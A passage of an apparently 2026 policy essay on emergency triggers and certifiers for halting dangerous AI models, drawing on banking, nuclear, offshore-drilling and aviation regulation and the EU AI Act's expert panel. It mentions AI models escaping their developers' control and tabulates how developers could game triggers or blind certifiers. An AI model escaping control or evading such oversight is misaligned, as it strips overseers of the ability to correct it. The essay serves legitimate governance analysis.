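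The main weakness of a capital trigger is that capital is a lagging indicator, as the GAO had already warned in 1991. A bank usually records a loss only after borrowers have fallen behind. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in loans and $20 million in capital, which puts it at the 2% threshold where the law first requires closure. If a tenth of the loans' value is already beyond recovery but the accounts don't yet show it, the bank's liabilities exceed its assets by $80 million.

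In 1995, David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King applied the new categories to banks from the 1980s and found that most of those at high risk of insolvency would not have counted as undercapitalised. Rebel Cole and Lawrence White (2017) estimated that closing more than 400 banks that failed between 2007 and 2014 earlier would have saved over a third of the cost. Their test for earlier closure adjusted capital for loans that borrowers had stopped repaying properly, so measuring capital better could have set off the trigger sooner.

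Banks can also manipulate the measurement, as IndyMac did when it backdated $18 million. Even so, prompt corrective action limited what a friendly official could do. Dochow could help IndyMac stay in the top category only by getting a false date into the accounts, whereas Danny Wall could decline to act against Lincoln Savings before the law was passed.

### What could trigger an order against an AI model?

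In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments set up crisis powers with trigger conditions defined in advance. They also point out that private companies control most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. Any trigger would therefore depend at least partly on the developer's own measurements.

| Trigger | Who would measure it | How a developer could game it | When it would fire |
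|---|---|---|---|
| An incident, such as an escape | The developer's monitors and staff | Monitor less; call the escape a testing fault | After something has gone wrong, but perhaps before anyone is hurt |
| A dangerous capability | The developer or outside testers | Test late; test without the tools a real attacker would use | Before release, if testing starts during training |
| Computing power used in training | The developer, with checks against its chips and electricity use | Split the work between models; train on another model's outputs | Before training finishes |
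| The pace of AI-led research | The developer, from internal data | Choose a flattering baseline; credit the gains to extra staff or chips | Possibly before the dangerous model exists |

Incidents are the AI trigger most like bank capital, because the danger is already real by the time one occurs. Quick reporting helps, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An incident is also harder to dispute than a test score, provided someone outside the company knows about it.

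Capability tests can serve as earlier triggers. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that approaches a yellow line needs more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. Zhang and colleagues also describe a rule in the EU code that developers should define at least one capability level that no current model has reached and estimate when they will reach it. A certifier could use those estimates to prepare its tests in advance.

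It is hard to turn a capability into a number. A law might start a freeze when a model raises novices' success at one stage of making a pathogen from 5% to 25%. But the result would depend on which novices the testers recruited, how long the novices had, and how hard the testers tried to get past the model's safeguards. A developer that ran the trial itself could get 24%, just below the threshold, without falsifying anything. Outside testers should run any test that can trigger an order, and they should keep some of the questions secret.

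Computing power is much easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger. An order against every model above 10²⁶ operations would stop many harmless products and miss a small model that specialised in viruses. It makes more sense to use computing power to decide when a certifier gets access to a model. The EU code similarly uses it as one of several signals for extra evaluations.

Faster AI research is perhaps the earliest warning sign, because a developer whose AI is rapidly improving its own successors may soon have models that nobody has tested. It is also the hardest sign to verify. One developer has already decided that it has reached such a threshold.

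### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary plan for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would meet it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the company were to "observe or expect" AI to make two years' normal progress in one, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling and the trend will likely lead to even faster progress.

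On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in an amended prospectus, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the filing:

- On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
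- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past.
- On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic deserves some credit for counting a forecast, as its policy allowed, before the evidence from released models was conclusive. A bank regulator, by contrast, has to wait for capital to fall. Anthropic may still have been late, because METR thought the company might have crossed the threshold 118 days earlier. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't crossed it by then.

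Outsiders can't check the forecast because the filing doesn't give the expected speed-up, the date, or the models concerned, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. The company's motives are also hard to judge, because investors might welcome news that its research was accelerating.

The declaration also required relatively little of Anthropic. At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, more alignment testing and regular risk reports under its policy, but the policy does not require it to stop training. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that it has contained the risk. That promise applies only if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

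In the earlier formula, C was small, so a low probability was enough. We can infer little from this about whether a developer would certify its own emergency if that meant switching off its main product.

A company can also rewrite its own trigger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 replaced this in February 2026, and Anthropic had issued four more versions by 8 July. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky writes in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not adopt similar ones.

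Anthropic says it made the change because the world may end up less safe if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue. That is a serious argument, but it supports a trigger that binds every developer, which only a government can impose. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and its board approves them, whereas an outside certifier would at least not be judging its own product.

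### Which parts of the FRONTIER Act speed a declaration?

The provisional order is the fastest part of the bill, and developers would have strong reasons to obey it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could spend up to ten years in prison. The order would normally cover later models trained largely on the banned model's outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it by training a copy.

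The 72-hour referral rule still lets the IVO delay, because the IVO decides when the 72 hours start. If three assessors put the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, 10% and 40%, the IVO could debate for a month before making the determination that starts the 72 hours. Congress could instead start them when any senior assessor records a probability above a stated figure, such as 5%. Assessors might then avoid writing numbers down, so the rule should also require each of them to record an estimate every week.

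Under another deadline, the most urgent reports may go to the wrong office. A developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The Under Secretary, whom the Secretary must consult about emergency orders, might not hear about it for another two days. The bill also makes the 72-hour report subject to an exception for these cases, so a developer could argue that telling law enforcement was enough. An added sentence could require the developer to tell both the agency and the Under Secretary.

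Once a referral arrives, the deadlines mostly protect the developer. The Secretary must answer the developer's requests within weeks, but can leave a referral that warns of mass death unanswered indefinitely. The obvious fix is to require the Secretary to answer referrals within a few days, with a freeze that takes effect automatically if the Secretary misses the deadline.

A 45-day limit on provisional orders reduces the harm from a false alarm, which should make the Secretary readier to act. But because a lapsed order cannot be repeated, a cautious Secretary might delay the first one until the case for a final order was nearly complete. Congress could remove that incentive by allowing one repeat order on the same facts, with notice to Congress.

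The Secretary's burden of proof probably favours delay, though how much depends on what "adequate evidence" means, which the bill doesn't define. In federal contracting, officials can suspend a company on "adequate evidence", meaning enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard would suit an emergency. But if a hearing officer wanted proof that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the evidence in the example would take 6.6 weeks to reach that level instead of 3.5. A Secretary who expected to lose the hearing might never issue the order.

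The developer also holds most of the evidence, so it gains from withholding or delaying it as long as the Secretary has to prove the case. Congress could greatly reduce that gain by splitting the burden of proof. The Secretary would first have to show a specified warning sign, such as an escape or a failed test. The developer would then have to show that the model was safe enough to keep running, and missing logs would count against the developer.

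Anthropic similarly recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument for safety if their models are above its thresholds, and that third parties ideally judge whether the argument is adequate. But proving safety can be impossible, and a hostile Secretary could use an impossible standard to punish a company. The warning sign therefore has to be specific, and the developer should only have to show that the risk is below a stated level.

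The best defence of the exclusivity clause is that it makes one person responsible. If several officials could stop a model, each might wait for another to take the blame. But having one responsible person only helps if that person is held accountable for failing to act. The bill could keep the clause but suspend it whenever the Secretary missed a deadline for answering a referral. If Congress later put an automatic trigger in another law, it would also have to mention Section 8 expressly.

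### False alarms, lobbying and unlisted dangers

Automatic triggers could produce many false alarms. If a certifier tests 20 models every week, and the test wrongly fails a safe model 1% of the time, there would be about ten false alarms a year. If real emergencies happened once a decade, more than 99% of alarms would be false. Requiring a model to fail a second, independent test with the same error rate would cut the false alarms to about one a decade. But if each test caught 90% of real emergencies, the pair would catch only 81%. Tests of the same model are also rarely independent, since a flaw in one often appears in the other.

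For this reason, no single AI test is reliable enough to trigger the automatic shutdown of a major model. One test result could reasonably justify a short freeze, preserving the logs and sending in a second team. Banking law also begins with less drastic steps and leaves closure until last. After an AI trigger, the steps would have to escalate far more quickly, over days rather than months.

Developers would lobby over the thresholds. The 1991 banking law originally also included standards for matters other than capital, such as loan quality. In 1994 Congress let regulators issue these as guidelines instead of binding regulations, which left capital as the main trigger. An AI developer could seek the same change, or ask for a pathogen threshold of 50% instead of 25%.

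Still, lobbying over a numerical threshold is easier to see than lobbying over a decision. A company has to argue for the threshold before it knows whose model will cross it, and opponents have months to reply. The greater risk is that a sensible threshold goes out of date. Congress could make each threshold expire after a year unless the certifier publishes a new justification, and let the certifier lower thresholds as well as raise them.

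A list of triggers will also leave out some dangers. In 2006 a bank could be well capitalised while holding many bad mortgages, and an AI model could pass every listed test while doing something dangerous that its testers had not anticipated. The certifier therefore needs to keep its general power to declare an emergency. The law should specify that an unmet trigger is not evidence of safety, so that a captured certifier can't easily use one as an excuse to wait.

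## Separate bodies, several certifiers and outside petitions

No matter how carefully Congress writes the triggers, an official will still have a general power to declare an emergency and may decline to use it. That official has less reason to decline if the job doesn't include helping the industry grow. A refusal also matters less if another body can declare an emergency, or if outsiders can demand an answer.

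### Taking promotion away from the safety regulator

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to promote civilian nuclear power and to keep it safe. These duties could conflict. In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, one of the agency's safety experts, recommended discouraging a type of reactor containment that he thought too weak. Joseph Hendrie, a senior safety official, replied that banning it was attractive in some ways but might well mean the end of nuclear power. The AEC went on accepting the design.

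Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to another agency. Many of the same people stayed, and Hendrie was chairing the NRC when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The presidential commission on the accident found that the old promotional outlook still influenced how the NRC regulated. American reactors have become much safer since then, but many of the most important reforms were prompted by the accident rather than the break-up.

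The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power in 2001, but it put off a shutdown its own staff had wanted. It had asked the owners of some reactors to check for cracks by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, wanted to keep it running until a planned stop in March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but the agency instead let the reactor run until 16 February 2002, 47 days past the deadline. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure.

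The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to limit FirstEnergy's costs, but the NRC's chairman disputed this. The agency didn't know about the hole when it agreed to wait, partly because FirstEnergy employees had misled it about earlier inspections. The company admitted this in 2006 and paid $28 million.

Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people and officials publicly vouched for the airline's safety. But the legislators who settled the final text said they were addressing public perceptions and did not expect the FAA to work differently. The FAA's trust in Boeing over the 737 MAX, two decades later, is consistent with that expectation.

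### The offshore regulator, split and reunited

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected their payments, and regulated their safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Interior Department then divided the three jobs among separate offices, and the new safety bureau opened in October 2011.

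The safety bureau was slow to improve, taking about a decade. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that it still relied on investigation procedures from before the disaster and had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. In 2015 the bureau had undone one of its own reforms by making environmental staff in the field report to regional managers again. It later fixed these problems, issuing new procedures from 2016 to 2021. According to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*, GAO found that the bureau had met all the criteria for restructuring offshore oversight. Much of the improvement consisted of better procedures that a combined agency could also have adopted.

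Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, tested the case for separation using the White House's ratings of federal programmes. Regulators with other jobs met their goals less well, on average, than other agencies. This supports separation, but the comparison can't show that the extra jobs caused the worse results, since agencies with several jobs may also have harder ones.

Carrigan also concluded that splitting an agency can make things worse when its tasks need close coordination. For example, an official who leases a patch of seabed should know what the safety inspectors think of drilling there. At MMS, most of the revenue staff already worked in Colorado, far from the inspectors on the Gulf coast, so moving them to another agency changed less than it seemed to. The Regulatory Review reports that Carrigan doubted that separating revenue collection from regulation would do much to prevent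 another spill. Carrigan gave more weight to political and public pressure for drilling, which would have reached the safety inspectors whatever agency they worked in.

On 10 July 2026 the Secretary of the Interior partly reversed the split by signing an order that reunited leasing and safety in a Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* keeps revenue collection separate and argues that the two bureaus had duplicated managers and computer systems. It also says that company failures, not the structure of MMS, were the main cause of the disaster. The presidential commission on the spill also blamed the companies first, but it criticised the regulator too and recommended an independent safety agency.

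Stevenson's *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (2026) reports that former investigators have warned the merger could weaken safety and environmental oversight. It is too early to know whether they are right. Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026) dates the plan's announcement to 3 April, so the whole change took 98 days. The reversal shows how easily a Secretary can undo a separation that an earlier Secretary made, whereas only Congress could put the AEC back together.

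### Commerce, Homeland Security or a new agency

The Secretary of Commerce, the certifier under the FRONTIER Act, would have the same conflict as the AEC. The department's founding law requires it to promote American commerce, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered it to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. A Secretary could try to persuade a foreign government to buy a model and then have to decide whether it was too dangerous to run, so the developer wouldn't need to lobby very hard.

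Commerce does have advantages, because it already houses the federal testing centre and controls exports of AI chips. Carrigan's argument about coordination would be a reason to keep both tasks near the certifier. Congress could leave the testers in Commerce and move only the power to declare an emergency.

Homeland Security, the certifier under the AI Kill Switch Act, has no general duty to promote AI. Its cybersecurity agency knows how to handle an attack on a power grid, but it relies on technology companies to report attacks voluntarily, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The agency also has little experience testing frontier models. The bill requires Homeland Security to consult Commerce, which promotes AI and could bring that interest back into the decision. On this evidence, Homeland Security has a weaker conflict of interest than Commerce but less access to expertise.

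In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) favours a new expert agency modelled on the NRC, with its own funding. She would also give it specific duties and deadlines, backed by rules that take effect automatically if it misses them. Davis-Besse is a reason to include those duties, since the NRC had discretion over the shutdown and chose to wait.

A separate agency may be more exposed to political control than it looks. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court now lets a President dismiss the people who run most independent agencies without giving a reason. Having its own money doesn't help an agency if its head doesn't want to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than Congress, partly to protect it from political pressure. But in February 2025 its acting director, whom President Trump had just appointed, declined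 to ask for the next payment.

A small agency with one task also has few outside allies. If its head stopped declaring emergencies, no farmers or exporters would notice the loss of a service. Separation still seems worthwhile because it removes one reason for delay with little downside, but nothing in these cases suggests it would be enough.

### Three certifiers instead of one

When several bodies can certify an emergency, one might act even if another is slow. Foreign regulators grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, and they didn't need its permission. Congress could similarly let several bodies declare an AI emergency, though it would have to change the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause.

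Suppose three bodies each have a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency and a 5% chance of seeing one that isn't there. Assume for now that they are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make the others more likely to make one. The chance that all three miss a real emergency is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so the chance that at least one recognises it is about 94%. The chance that at least two recognise it is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%. The same calculations with 5% in place of 60% give the chances of a false alarm.

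| Who must agree | Real emergencies detected | False alarms | Detection if the developer can blind every certifier at once 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single certifier | 60% | 5% | 42% |
| Any one of three | 94% | 14% | 66% |
| Two of three | 65% | 0.7% | 45% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% | 15% |

Requiring two of three certifiers to agree catches more emergencies than relying on a single certifier, and produces fewer false alarms. Letting any one of the three declare an emergency catches far more emergencies than the two-of-three rule, but produces about 20 times as many false alarms. If the three bodies examined ten harmless cases a year, the any-one rule would produce about 1.4 false alarms a year, and the two-of-three rule would produce one every 14 years.

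Which of these rules is better depends on how often referrals turn out to be real emergencies. If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the any-one rule does better when more than about 5% of referrals are real. Congress could also combine the rules by letting any one body order a short freeze but requiring two to order a shutdown. A developer would then have to capture all three bodies to prevent a freeze, and a politician who wanted to punish a company with a shutdown would have to win over two.

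### When the certifiers share a weakness

The last column of the table shows how much the any-one rule depends on the certifiers being independent. A developer might keep evidence from every certifier at once by withholding a log from the one assessor they all rely on. The rule would then detect 66% of emergencies, only a little more than a single certifier with full access.

Suppose instead that each body has its own assessors and its own access, and the developer has a separate 30% chance of blinding each one. Each body's chance of detection falls to 42%, but the chance that at least one notices is still 80%. Under a two-of-three rule, separate access lowers the chance of detection to 38%, from 45% when the developer has a 30% chance of blinding all three at once. A majority rule needs two bodies to see the evidence, so detection becomes less likely when any of them loses access.

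Giving each body separate access makes leaks more likely. If each has a 5% chance of leaking a developer's secrets in a given year, the chance that at least one of three does so is about 14%. The bodies could reduce that risk by reading the evidence in one secure room, but whoever ran the room could then keep all three out. It would be safer to give each body two or three vetted readers with their own logins.

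Political control can also make several certifiers fail together. If the three were the Secretaries of Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy, the President could fire them all, and one call to the White House might stop all three from certifying an emergency. A state certifier would not answer to the President. California's planned shutdown power could make it such a certifier, but several leading developers are based and pay taxes there, so the state has its own interest in their success.

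Shared beliefs are harder to remove through institutional design. The FDIC and the OTS had different incentives, but both trusted Washington Mutual's mortgages for years. Certifiers who had all trained at the same few developers might make the same mistake about a model, even if they worked for separate bodies.

Critics of several certifiers also worry about divided responsibility, since each body may assume that another will act. Under the any-one rule, three certifiers are more likely than one to detect an emergency unless each becomes so careless that its chance of detection drops from 60% to below about 26%. Under the two-of-three rule, they lose this advantage if each one's chance drops below 57%. The objection is therefore strong against a majority rule but fairly weak against letting any one certifier declare an emergency.

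Finding enough specialists is also a problem. If a government split twelve specialists who understand frontier models equally among three bodies, each team of four might be worse than the original team. The bodies could share routine tests and each keep only a small separate team to interpret the results.

### Giving outsiders a place at the table

A developer normally has to persuade only the certifier. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a public-interest group as a third party, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

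For AI, a safety nonprofit with a few security-cleared staff could read an IVO's referral and attend the meeting where the developer offered a repair instead of a shutdown. If the Secretary accepted a weak repair, the group could ask a court to intervene. An agreement like the one John Shaffer made with McDonnell Douglas over the DC-10 would be much harder to reach with an outside group present.

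A company might capture the group too. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to let groups compete for the seat, so that a captured one would risk losing it to a tougher rival. That works less well in a small field with few donors. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round, is also a major donor to AI safety groups. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an investigation that found close ties between a supposedly independent UN panel and donors who had financed AI companies the panel assessed. A group should have to disclose such ties before it gets the seat, though they don't show that anyone's advice was wrong.

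Competition for the seat can also reward the group that demands the most. A group funded by donations from frightened people may ask for a shutdown every time. That is a reason to let it petition for a decision that the certifier must then make, but not to give it the certifier's role.

### Petitions

Under current American law, an outsider can rarely force an official to act against a company. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners on death row wanted the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs the agency had not approved for that use. The Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, unless Congress has set standards for that decision. A court would probably treat a Secretary's refusal to declare an AI emergency the same way.

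A petition can work when the statute sets a standard. In October 1999, environmental groups and other organisations petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that the agency had to give reasons grounded in the Clean Air Act. In December 2009, ten years after the petition, the agency made a formal finding, quite like an emergency declaration, that the gases endangered the public.

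A petition about an AI emergency would need an answer within days. Kornbluh suggests citizen suits like those in environmental law, and enforcement by state attorneys general. Ordinary citizen suits are too slow, since someone who sues the Environmental Protection Agency for neglecting a duty under the Clean Air Act must usually give 60 days' notice first. Congress could instead let petitioners demand a written answer from the Secretary within five days, and let a court order the Secretary to answer without dictating the answer.

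Too many petitions would overwhelm the certifier. If each took three days of one specialist's time, an office of 40 could handle about 66 a week if it did nothing else. It would make sense to limit the right to people likely to have evidence, such as assessors who have tested the model. State attorneys general are also good candidates because they have public staff. The July bill lets them opt in to receive IVO referrals but gives them no right to an answer.

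### Whistleblowers and dissenters

A developer's own employees may have the best evidence. Dan Applegate's 1972 warning about the DC-10's cargo door reached his managers at Convair and went no further. A protected route to the FAA might have got it to officials who were already worried about the door.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the main protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, so an engineer on a product team who happened to discover that an AI had escaped might not qualify. Since nobody can predict who will see the first sign of an emergency, a federal law should cover every employee and contractor.

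Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone with millions of dollars in shares. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, but an emergency order collects no money, so Congress would have to fund any reward separately. The reward should probably be paid for evidence that turns out to be genuine, whether or not the Secretary declares an emergency, because a reward that depended on a declaration would tempt people to exaggerate.

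The certifier's own staff also need a way to register dissent. The NRC lets employees file a formal "differing professional opinion", which other experts must review. An AI certifier could attach any dissent to the Secretary's written refusal and send both to Congress within three days, the deadline the July bill already sets for reporting orders. The public could read the dissent later. Staff might sometimes dissent just to protect themselves from a future inquiry, but ten written dissents would still be harder for a Secretary to ignore than a verbal warning.

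### The power to recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. Companies therefore have less to gain by lobbying it, and the board can ignore the cost of grounding an aircraft or the embarrassment of admitting a mistake. Agencies and companies adopt roughly four-fifths of its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department and explain any refusal.

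The DC-10 is a counterexample, because the FAA had made neither of the investigators' recommendations compulsory by the time of the Paris crash. Two years after the Windsor accident, Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation but didn't give the board power to issue orders.

An AI incident board could be allowed to collect logs and interview staff after any escape, then publicly recommend declaring an emergency. The Secretary might get three days to respond. The 90 days allowed for responding to NTSB recommendations would be far too long, since a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts only 45. The board would also need its own specialists. The NTSB lets manufacturers take part in its investigations because they know the aircraft, but a board that relied on developers in the same way could share their blind spots.

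### The EU's scientific panel

Under the European Union's AI Act, a scientific panel of outside experts can start an official process against a dangerous AI model by sending a "qualified alert" to the AI Office. This office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June.

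The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, during which they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant facts about close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

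These rules are stricter about present jobs than past or future ones. They set no cooling-off period, so a member could leave the panel and join a developer the next day. The membership list published by the European Commission includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The rules clearly cover a contract between a developer and a panel member, but it is less clear whether they cover a contract with the member's organisation. People with this background are also the most likely to recognise a dangerous model, so having them step aside from particular cases seems better than excluding them from the panel.

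The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for being classed as a systemic risk. Suspicion is a low threshold, which should help the panel act early. But an alert needs a majority of all members, or 31 votes if every seat is filled.

If the panel wants documents from a developer, a third of its members must support the request, and the AI Office then decides whether it is necessary and proportionate. Only the member leading the task and up to two contributors can read the documents. The other 57 would have to vote on an alert largely by trusting those three. Limiting access protects trade secrets, but a developer could stop an alert by casting doubt on the three who had read the evidence.

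The AI Office has two weeks to act on an alert or close it. The FRONTIER Act sets no such deadline for referrals, so the EU's design is better in that respect. But the two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can keep asking for more information. The office must explain a refusal to request documents, but the regulation doesn't expressly require reasons for closing an alert. It also doesn't mention publishing a minority view, so a failed vote of 30 to 30 might never become public. Confidentiality rules would stop a frustrated member from publishing the evidence on their own.

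Even a unanimous alert doesn't oblige the European Commission to act. It "may" demand documents and evaluate the model. *Article 93* also allows it to ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A binding promise is better than the voluntary bulletins McDonnell Douglas issued, but negotiating one gives the developer a similar chance to delay.

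The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The small team is a weakness, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers also still decide what counts as a conclusive safety test and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these decisions as choices.

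The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, and then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November) says the office asked about every breach of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. Representative Casar had asked Anthropic a similar question in August and didn't get a full answer, but the AI Office can fine a company that doesn't reply properly. The Commission's update mentions no qualified alert, so the two-week deadline appears to be untested.

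A wider body may follow. In September the Commission and the leaders and ministers of 21 countries asked UN members to consider an international organisation that would check compliance and convene governments when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China and Britain did not sign the call (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Without the United States and China, the organisation could warn about most frontier models but would have little power to stop any of them.
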